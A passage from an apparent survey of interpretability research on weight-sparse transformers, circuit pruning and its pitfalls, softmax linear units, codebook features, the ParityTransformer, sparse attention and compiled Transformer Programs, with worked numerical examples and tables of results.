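The last row omits 11 attention channels, 48 neurons and 1,217 connections that also take part. To get a simple description, Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. For one node, they tested whether a contribution was redundant by replacing it with a linear function of the node it seemed to duplicate. The replacement raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while removing the contribution raised it by 0.004.

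Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers had picked them because they looked simple.

### A replication that questions the circuits

A 2026 replication confirmed the main pattern but found that the pruned circuits could be misleading. It compared sparse and dense transformers trained on short, simple stories and pruned for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a period and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense models on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

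The author then made up a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few. Other researchers had earlier got good results on vision tasks by masking networks with random weights. A search over masks can evidently build a mechanism from available parts, even if the network never used them that way.

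Comparing activations before and after pruning also showed that the pruned circuit omits a step the full model performs. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. After pruning, that head attends equally to every token, because pruning removed everything that determines where it attends. The head still works because its remaining value channels respond only to names, so attention to other words adds almost nothing.

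Some nodes changed roles after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguishes questions from statements and helps choose the punctuation. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question, so it can't be distinguishing questions from statements there.

The most serious failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when Leo fell over, Mia helped him". Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit the examples equally well.

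| First name | Second name | Right answer | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the names differed in gender and 81% when they didn't, so it can't have been relying on Rule 2. The author pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender. An analyst who read one of these circuits would have described an algorithm that the full model doesn't use.

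In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had already found this kind of divergence without pruning. They trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types, then simplified the vectors that determine attention. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but failed on new patterns that the original handled correctly. Forcing the model to attend to a single token, by contrast, made it slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. Agreement on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a simplified model works the same way as the original.

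### The layer-normalization loophole

Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, which rescales each vector in the stream according to its size. Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, so the vectors shrink, and normalization then enlarges what is left.

Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favors the right token, for a total of 5, and normalization divides the vector by 10, giving a final value of 0.5. Pruning then removes all but two of these nodes, along with most of the rest of the model. The two nodes add only 0.2, but if the smaller vector makes normalization divide by 0.4, the final value is again 0.5. The two nodes appear to have the same effect as all 50, although with the original divisor of 10 they would have given only 0.02.

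The replication's author closed this loophole by recording the divisors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender sentences in a model with a stream of 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024. The difference may be an artifact of the pruning settings, which the author tuned once for each model and task and reused for all 100 runs. Either way, fixing the divisors doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

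According to the author, the results show that the pruning method is flawed but are little evidence about whether sparse training itself is a good idea. The author also set pruned nodes to zero in most of the replication's experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the author later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task.

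Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires the model to still work when each supposedly irrelevant node takes any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average. In early experiments, they found this requirement much harder to satisfy. Causal scrubbing also requires that any two values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. They tested something close to this by restricting each node to two possible values, which worked for many tasks but not all. Two values are too few for the bracket-depth node, for example, which has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

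They defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The normalization loophole is a clear counterexample, because there the unusual state makes the small circuit succeed.

### Stricter ways to find circuits

One suggested remedy is to test circuits the way Bushnaq and colleagues test parameter decompositions, by removing some of the supposedly unneeded parts as well as all of them at once. If one node adds 3 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shows that it matters. An adversary that picks the most damaging set of parts to remove must be limited, or it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Requiring it to use the same set for a whole batch of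 inputs prevents it from tailoring the damage to each input.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) proposes replacing a node's activation with the one it has on a slightly altered input, such as a sentence with the opposite pronoun. The replacement values come from real text and carry the wrong answer, so the circuit has to produce the right answer despite misleading information. Gao and colleagues had tried a similar method and disliked the results. In the task with sets and strings, both versions of a prompt contain the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so the search doesn't find the part of the circuit that copies it.

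*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applied several corrections together to image classifiers. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Normalization never divided by less than it did in the full model. Zhang also trimmed the circuits to agree equally well with their models before comparing them, because a circuit allowed to match its model less closely can be smaller.

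The models were vision transformers that had 70% or 90% of their weights removed after ordinary training and were then trained further to recover accuracy. A circuit for recognizing one class of object took up 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the four main pruned models. The circuits in the pruned models contained about 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because those models had fewer weights everywhere. Without the correction to normalization, their circuits would have looked smaller.

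These models were trained with all their weights, and most were removed afterward, so training had less opportunity to adapt their structure to having few connections than it did in the models of Gao and colleagues. Zhang's result doesn't contradict theirs, but it raises a question about the 16-fold difference, which is in the number of edges. A sparse network has few edges per node by design, so its circuits would have fewer edges even if they involved as many nodes. The replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks, though it used the pruning method that its author later criticized. Comparing dense models with models trained to be sparse, using corrected pruning and counting both nodes and edges, would settle the question.

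### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single nonzero weights rather than task circuits. They examine which inputs a weight matters for, using text like the model's training data. This avoids most of the dispute about pruning because the rest of the model keeps running normally.

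They set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at each token. A language model then looks at the most affected places and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places have in common. A function might return "true" if the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function f, they run the model with the weight switched on only where f is true, and again with it switched on only where f is false:

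recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

L₀ is the normal loss, and L_off is the loss with the weight always off. Suppose L₀ is 2.3400 and L_off is 2.3410. If the loss is 2.3401 with the weight on only where f is true, the recovery is 0.9, so those places account for nearly all of the weight's effect. If the loss is 2.3408 with the weight on only where f is false, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75. A function must also be false for at least half of all tokens, so one that picks tokens at random has an expected score of at most about 0.5.

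A function may happen to fit the text it was written for, so they scored it again on new text. In the strictest version, its average score over ten further samples had to be reliably high. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The middle rows show a sparse model and a dense model with the same architecture, both from the replication.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
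|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the strictest measure, sparse training made single weights in the two story models about six times as likely to have a short explanation. This addresses a question the replication left open, because it concerns the trained network and doesn't depend on finding a small circuit. The comparison favors sparse models, though, because a dense model can spread one function over thousands of weights, each with an effect too small to detect by testing a single weight. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had robust explanations, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

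The explanations also show detail that a description of a whole neuron would miss. A neuron in the Python model that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speech has 86 input weights. Six of the 20 strongest respond to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", and three others reduce the neuron's activation on "thought" and "believed".

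Whether a weight counts as explainable depends on what the explanation can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the explanatory function was given only the current token, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function was also given the previous eight tokens. Such functions still can't express concepts like "this phrase refers to a person", so the method probably misses some weights with a simple role. Changing the language model that produced the explanations shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always had higher rates.

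Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no robust explanation. An explanation gives only the inputs on which a weight matters, not what the weight contributes there, and each explanation comes from a separate search. Because the network is sparse, an analyst knows in advance that a neuron has few connections to check, but not what any of them will mean.

### Bridges from sparse models to dense ones

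Because sparse models are so inefficient, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one and connected the two with bridges before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards mixed models, which begin in one network and continue in the other after a bridge, for matching the dense model's predictions. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so choosing each from either network would give 2⁸, or 256, mixtures, but training uses only those that switch networks once.

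The researchers then tested whether a readable node in the sparse model corresponds to something in the dense one. For the string-closing task, they chose a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They computed how its activation differs between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string, used the bridge to translate the difference, and added the result to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The probability that the dense model would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

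A second test used a channel for whether the current line should end in a colon, as "while True" does and "return True" does not. Making the dense model's "return True" look more like "while True" raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply than in the first test. The researchers selected both examples, and they call the work preliminary. Steering the dense model this way shows that the translated direction affects its answer, but not that the model computes the answer with the same circuit.

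Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for shared circuits more directly, although without bridges. They trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with 416 million parameters to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. Between the dense version and one with 75% of its weights at zero, the overlap of the most important groups of connections was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random. The overlap of the most important attention heads was 0.028 when ties in their scores were broken at random. The program had originally given 0.666 because many heads had tied scores and it took tied heads in numerical order.

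Two networks can run the same algorithm with different components, so low overlap doesn't rule out a common mechanism. In one pair of examples, the dense and sparse models used different components but followed a similar path from reading the premises to writing the answer. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and what a random baseline gives, since each can change the conclusion.

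Another approach is to make a dense model's weights sparse after training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Every number passed from A to B becomes a new unit that depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs. The paper applies this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then adjusts the nonzero values with a little further training. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (26.77 million).

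Decomposing GPT-2 took 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on, while training the sparse model from scratch took 2.9 billion. Yan and colleagues also compared circuits from the two models on four tasks. On two of them, deleting the circuit found in the model trained from scratch barely reduced performance or even improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary for the behavior. Deleting the circuits from the decomposed GPT-2 hurt performance on all four. The model trained from scratch was much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, with only about 68% of its weights at zero, and its activations had no sparsity limit.

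## Experiments with sparse activations and sparse attention

A designer can limit how many units are active on any one input, or how many earlier tokens an attention head attends to. Unlike setting weights to zero, which removes connections on every input, this can leave all the network's weights in place. The analyst then has fewer active parts to follow at a time.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt with transformers changed only the activation function of the MLP layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, noted that interpretability researchers are unusual among reverse engineers because they can also design the hardware. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

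SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should make training more likely to give important features their own neurons.

SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. An extra layer normalization after SoLU restored the performance, and Elhage and colleagues used this version for most of their experiments. Some of them judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two looking at the texts where it was most active, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

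In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. The researchers also found readable neurons in early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. One of these neurons responds to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans.

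### Features hidden by normalization

The normalization that restored performance also let features bypass the constraint. For example, a layer of eight neurons might represent two features of equal overall size, one on a single neuron and the other spread over four. The table shows each feature's values on the neurons that represent it.

| | Input | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
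| Feature on one neuron | 4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Feature on four neurons | 2 on each | 0.44 on each | 1.0 on each |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to a quarter of the other's overall size, but normalization makes the two equal again, so later layers receive both at full strength. The evaluators looked at activations before normalization, where the spread-out feature is easy to miss.

To check whether trained models do this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the finding that performance recovered only when the model could rescale small activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their main measure too, because a neuron can have one clear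 meaning when strongly active and other meanings when weakly active, and the evaluators had seen only strong activations.

When a constraint limits one quantity, training may move complexity into another that nobody measures. The measured part then becomes easier to read even if the whole network doesn't. Normalization caused a similar problem for the pruned circuits discussed earlier by making two nodes look as effective as fifty.

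### Codebook features

Weak activations can't carry hidden information if every unit is either fully on or fully off. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replace a layer's activations with the sum of k vectors, called codes, from a learned list, called a codebook. They choose the k codes closest in direction to the original activations, and a chosen code always contributes the same vector. They add codebooks to a trained model and then train it further.

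In one test, a small transformer predicted the output of a machine that moves at random among 100 states, each with ten possible successors. Some codes came to represent a single state, and others a state together with the digit that follows it. The second kind alone has 686 combinations, while each MLP layer had only 128 neurons. When a code for a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neurons, set to detect the same share of cases, reached 70.5%. Replacing the MLP codes with those for another state made the model predict as if the machine were in that state.

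However, this model could use only one code at a time in each codebook, and 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original. A version that used 128 codes at a time reached 96%, but an analyst would have to read many more codes at each step.

Tamkin and colleagues also found codes for topics in a language model with 410 million parameters. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. However, a code is not always active on the words it relates to. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the neighboring word "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

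### Directions computed from an index

A learned codebook takes up memory in every layer, and the model has to compare its activations with every code. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) introduce the ParityTransformer in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. It uses a dictionary that is fixed before training and computed when needed. They hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will lead to interpretable features if the network has to express its activations with only a few of those directions.

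Each direction depends only on its index i, the entry's number in the dictionary:

φᵢ = (1/√d) · R(M · bits(i))

Here d is the width of the residual stream, and bits(i) is the index i written in binary. M is a fixed table of zeros and ones, and each row selects some of the index's bits for one coordinate of the stream. R makes that coordinate positive if an even number of the selected bits are 1, and negative otherwise. The model is named after parity, which is whether a count is even or odd.

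Consider a stream with four coordinates and indexes of three bits. Every entry below has size 1/2, so the table gives only the sign.

| Coordinate | Bits it checks | Index 3 (011) | Index 5 (101) | Index 6 (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | + | − | − |
| 2 | Second | − | + | − |
| 3 | Third | − | − | + |
| 4 | First and second | − | − | + |

The first two bits of index 5 are 1 and 0. They contain an odd number of 1s, so the fourth coordinate is negative. The directions for 3 and 5 agree in two coordinates and differ in two, so their dot product is 0 and they are perpendicular. The directions for 5 and 6 agree in one coordinate and differ in three, so their dot product is −1/2. Three bits produce eight directions in four dimensions, and the dot product of any two different directions is at most 1/2 in absolute value.

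Two such directions are nearly perpendicular when they differ in about half their coordinates. Mack and colleagues therefore took M from the theory of error-correcting codes, using a construction that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. They proved that the dot product of any two directions in the dictionary is at most

2/√d + 1/d

in size. For their larger models, d is 2,048 and the bound is about 0.045, so any two directions are within three degrees of perpendicular. M has only 2,048 rows of 22 bits, or less than six kilobytes. Storing the 32,768 directions that these models use would take 67 million numbers.

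The first d entries in the dictionary don't follow the formula. They are the coordinates of the stream, so scoring them takes almost no computation, and the search for active features starts with them. The small three-level model has 1,024 coordinates and keeps the 16 most active. Each of these has 256 "children", whose indexes come from flipping fixed sets of bits in the parent's index. The model scores the children, keeps the best 32, and then selects 64 more from their children in the same way. In total, it scores at most 13,312 of the 131,072 entries. The search can miss a direction that fits the activations well if it selected none of that direction's parents.

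Before each MLP layer, the model replaces the stream's vector with a weighted sum of the selected directions, rescaled to the original length. The two-level models, which the researchers used for their interpretability tests, select 48 directions in total. The MLP can't use any direction outside this selection, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes activations that the model continues to use in full.

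Attention heads still read the full stream. In early experiments, placing the bottleneck before attention gave a similar prediction loss but less interpretable features. The dictionary therefore covers the input to each MLP, and complexity could remain in attention.

### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Mack and colleagues compared a 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer with a dense model of the same size and similar prediction loss, and trained sparse autoencoders on the dense model. The ParityTransformer needs several times as much training compute to match the dense model's loss. The table gives results for two types of autoencoder on SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

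| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognize properties such as a text's language or a person's profession from a few features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that high accuracy with few features means that each property corresponds to a small number of them. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what activates a feature, and the description is tested to see how well it works. The ParityTransformer did slightly better on sparse probing but clearly worse on automated interpretability, which means its features were harder to describe.

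The ParityTransformer's largest advantage was in feature absorption. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for "snake". Absorption occurs when the first is inactive on "snake" because the second already carries the information about the letter. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that information can be present even when its feature is inactive. The SAEBench test described in *Feature Hedging* (2025) measures absorption with a task about the first letters of words. The ParityTransformer showed almost none. This may partly follow from its design, because training can't rotate the direction for "snake" toward the one for "starts with S".

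The probing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues also did well on this kind of test. They scored 0.69 and fully trained ones scored 0.72, a larger gap than the one between the ParityTransformer and the TopK autoencoder. These results support the idea that a useful dictionary need not be learned, but a better argument for the ParityTransformer's features is that its MLPs have to use them.

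Mack and colleagues tested this argument by editing features. In one task, they tried to make the model continue "The nurse said that" with the pronoun it would use for a doctor. The other two tasks were choosing the right name in a sentence and choosing a later year in a date range. On all three, changing the answer took fewer edits with the ParityTransformer than with the autoencoders. The advantage was smallest on the name task, which depends mainly on attention.

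However, the way edits were counted favored the ParityTransformer. Replacing one active feature with another counted as one edit for the ParityTransformer but two for an autoencoder, because switching the old feature off and switching the new one on were counted separately. The date task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts in each run.

A successful edit doesn't necessarily reveal the model's usual mechanism either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an edit that combines a component that tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Something similar could have happened here. The sums of selected directions normally go only into the MLP, but the researchers wrote the edited sum into the residual stream after the MLP, where later attention heads could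 also read it.

They also steered both models toward 100 concepts, such as religion or war, and had a language model rate the results. The ParityTransformer's average concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model, and its text stayed more fluent as steering grew stronger. But the scale runs from 0 to 2, with 0.5 meaning "very subtle hints", so neither model was steered far on average. The ParityTransformer was steered at many layers and the dense model at one, because these settings had worked best for each.

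In a final experiment, Mack and colleagues trained a small ParityTransformer to follow "deploy" with "confidential", then used its features to search for the documents it had learned this from. The features did about as well as autoencoders trained on the same model, although precision was low for both. This suggests a practical benefit, since the built-in features were available at every layer without training a separate autoencoder for each.

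### Does a fixed dictionary work like a memory layout?

Before training starts, an analyst knows the direction of every entry in a ParityTransformer's dictionary and the limit on how much any two entries overlap. Every MLP input follows this scheme. The residual stream also cannot be rotated freely, because a rotated vector would generally need different dictionary entries.

But the scheme gives only the addresses of candidate variables, not their meanings. In a compiled program, an analyst can use the calling convention to learn which register holds a function's first argument. No such convention specifies whether entry 5,000 will stand for a language, a profession or something with no name, and nothing in training makes that entry mean the same thing in two models. The analyst is in roughly the position of a decompiler that has listed a function's stack slots but still has to find out what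 they hold. The list is useful, since finding candidate variables is the step that Olah considers essential.

An entry can also have more than one meaning. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative activations of the same entry usually represent unrelated concepts, so they treat each entry as two features. Unlike codes in a codebook, features also vary in strength, and weak activations could mean something different from strong ones.

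Gradient routing, by contrast, gave one coordinate a known meaning, "California", but left the rest of the residual stream unassigned. A closer equivalent of a documented memory layout would list every location and its role.

### Sparse attention added after training

In ordinary attention, each token gives every earlier token at least a little weight. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take a trained model and teach it to close most of these connections. They multiply each attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1:

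probability that the gate is open = σ(q · k)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), q is the query vector of the token that reads and k is the key vector of the token it might read from. If q · k is 5, the gate is open 99.3% of the time, and if it is −5, only 0.7% of the time.

Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates on the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a target τ:

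maximize over λ > 0, minimize over the weights: (expected open gates) + λ · (loss − τ)

The multiplier λ falls when the loss is below the target, which puts more pressure on the gates, and rises when the loss is above it. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable loss, and training determines how sparse the attention becomes.

| | Loss before | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
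| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. In the sparse GPT-2, the average head kept far fewer than one connection per token. Many heads in the original GPT-2 directed much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it was. In the sparse version, this nearly disappeared from the sixth layer onward, presumably because a head no longer has to attend to any token.

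The best result came from a small model trained from the start with a similar penalty. It learned to add two-digit numbers by reading the digits in the relevant column in one layer and, in the next, reading the carry only when there was one. An ordinary model got the same answers with attention spread over all positions.

To measure circuits in the larger models, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect on a task and counted how many they needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the count fell from 61 heads to 9, and the remaining heads looked more clearly like induction heads. Across the other tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

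The number of heads is more informative than the number of connections, because sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open connections than the original overall, which alone makes its circuits look smaller. Edge counts in models with sparse weights have the same problem.

Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which ordinarily don't explain how attention carries one feature's influence to another. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and traced each link in the graphs back to attention heads. In the sparse model, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of a link's strength. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours.

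A token behind a closed gate still affects how strongly the head attends to the other tokens, because the softmax includes every token before the gates act. Suppose a head divides q · k by 8 before the softmax, as GPT-2's heads do, and q · k is 5 for one token and −5 for nine others. The first token gets 28% of the attention. If q · k is −20 for the nine others instead, the first token gets 72%, though the nine gates are almost always closed in both cases. The method's count of open gates doesn't include this influence. The method also doesn't limit how much information an open connection carries or what the MLP layers do with that information.

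The open gates also change from one text to the next, so an analyst can't list the connections in advance, as they could for a network with sparse weights. The sparse circuits only partly match those of the original model. In GPT-2, the most important heads for a task overlapped by 40% to 50% between the two versions. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganization as the purpose of the method, but an explanation of the sparse model may not hold for the original and has to be checked there.

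## Experiments with program-like operations and named concepts

Sparsity limits how many parts of a network an analyst has to follow, but training still determines what each part computes and represents. Some researchers fix more of this in advance by allowing the network only operations that translate into program code, or by giving it a list of human concepts to represent.

### Compiling programs into transformers

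Weiss and colleagues designed RASP in 2021. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes this original version, which is stricter than the D-RASP dialect discussed earlier. Its "select" operation marks each pair of positions 1 if a chosen rule holds and 0 if not, and its "aggregate" operation averages only over the positions marked 1.

For example, a program can count how often each letter of "abbc" occurs by selecting positions that hold the same letter:

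| Letter | a | b | b | c | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Attention computes averages, so turning the 1s into a count takes an MLP layer as well as an attention layer.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. Researchers can check an explanation of the resulting network against its source program, which ordinary networks don't have. But someone has to write that program first, and nobody knows how to write one that predicts text as well as a trained language model.

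### Training a network that converts into code

Friedman and colleagues kept Tracr's layout but learned the program through training, and they call the resulting networks Transformer Programs. In the basic version, every variable has k possible values and occupies k coordinates of the residual stream, with a 1 in the coordinate for its current value and zeros in the others. Each attention head or MLP writes its output to new coordinates, so variables never overlap.

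An attention head reads three variables. A table pairs each value of the first variable with one value of the second. The head takes the first variable's value at the current position, finds the nearest earlier or later position where the second variable has the paired value, and copies the third variable from there. If no position matches, it copies the third variable from the start of the text. An MLP is a lookup table, which has 64 rows if the MLP reads two variables with eight values each.

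Choosing a variable or a table entry is all or nothing, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. During training, the network therefore uses a mixture of the options. Each option has an adjustable score, to which the method adds random noise, and its share of the mixture is

share of option i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sᵢ is the score with noise and τ is a number called the temperature. If two options have scores of 1 and 0, their shares depend on the temperature as follows.

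| Temperature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Training lowers the temperature gradually so that it can try many combinations before settling on one. Afterward, the method keeps the most probable option everywhere and prints the resulting network as Python code that computes exactly the same thing. Huang and colleagues, who decompiled ordinary transformers, had to search for a program and then test how well it matched.

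In one task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network has to give the number that followed the same letter earlier, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. With two layers of one head each, it learned a program that amounts to two lines:

```
previous = token at the position before this one
answer   = token at the position where previous equals my token
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
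|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| previous | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The program matches the final "a" to the "a" stored at position 2 and copies the token at that position, which is 1. This mechanism is an induction head, which also appears in ordinary transformers. The program answered every test example correctly.

The actual code is less tidy than these two lines. It lists a source for each position instead of using the rule "the position before this one", and the source listed for position 9 is position 0 instead of 8. Evidently this does no harm, but a reader has to work that out.

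### Which tasks it learned

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. The inputs had at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others.

| Task | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol's occurrences | abbc → 1221 | 100% |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.8% |
| Reverse | abbc → cbba | 99.8% |
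| Check one type of bracket |()) → valid only up to the last symbol | 99.3% |
| Check two types of bracket | ({}) → valid | 99.1% |
| Count the distinct symbols that are equally frequent | abbc → 2112 | 98.4% |
| List symbols by frequency | abbc → bac | 75.7% |

Both Transformer Programs and ordinary transformers became less accurate on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, but in the hardest setting the Transformer Programs were more than 50 percentage points behind. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand but gradient descent failed to find one. The learned solutions are also larger than necessary. Weiss and colleagues' programs for sorting and reversing need two layers and one attention head, while the best learned models had three layers with eight heads each.

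### Are long learned programs readable?

One program that sorts with over 99% accuracy is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights that combine its results into an answer. One of its attention heads looks for a 1 when filling the first or second position and for a 4 when filling the third to sixth. If it finds a 1, the program becomes more likely to answer 1 in the early positions. The program adds up many such clues, some sensible and others brittle.

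A person can check any of these lines, and Friedman and colleagues used an ordinary Python debugger to trace how heads in two layers worked together. But nobody reading the lines in order would find a sorting procedure. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that learned programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive" and suggest reading the larger ones as collections of separate functions. Reading such a program is similar to reading correct decompiler output in which every variable has a placeholder name.

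The difficulty of saying what a learned value means is clearer in a program that labels people, places and organizations in news articles. Its F1 score was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most common label. The program describes each word with four variables of 32 values each, and training decides which words share a value. One value of the third variable is easy to name because it covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another covers "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper", and another includes "at" and "In" but also "Saturday" and "match". If the preceding word has this last value, the program is more likely to label the current word as a place.

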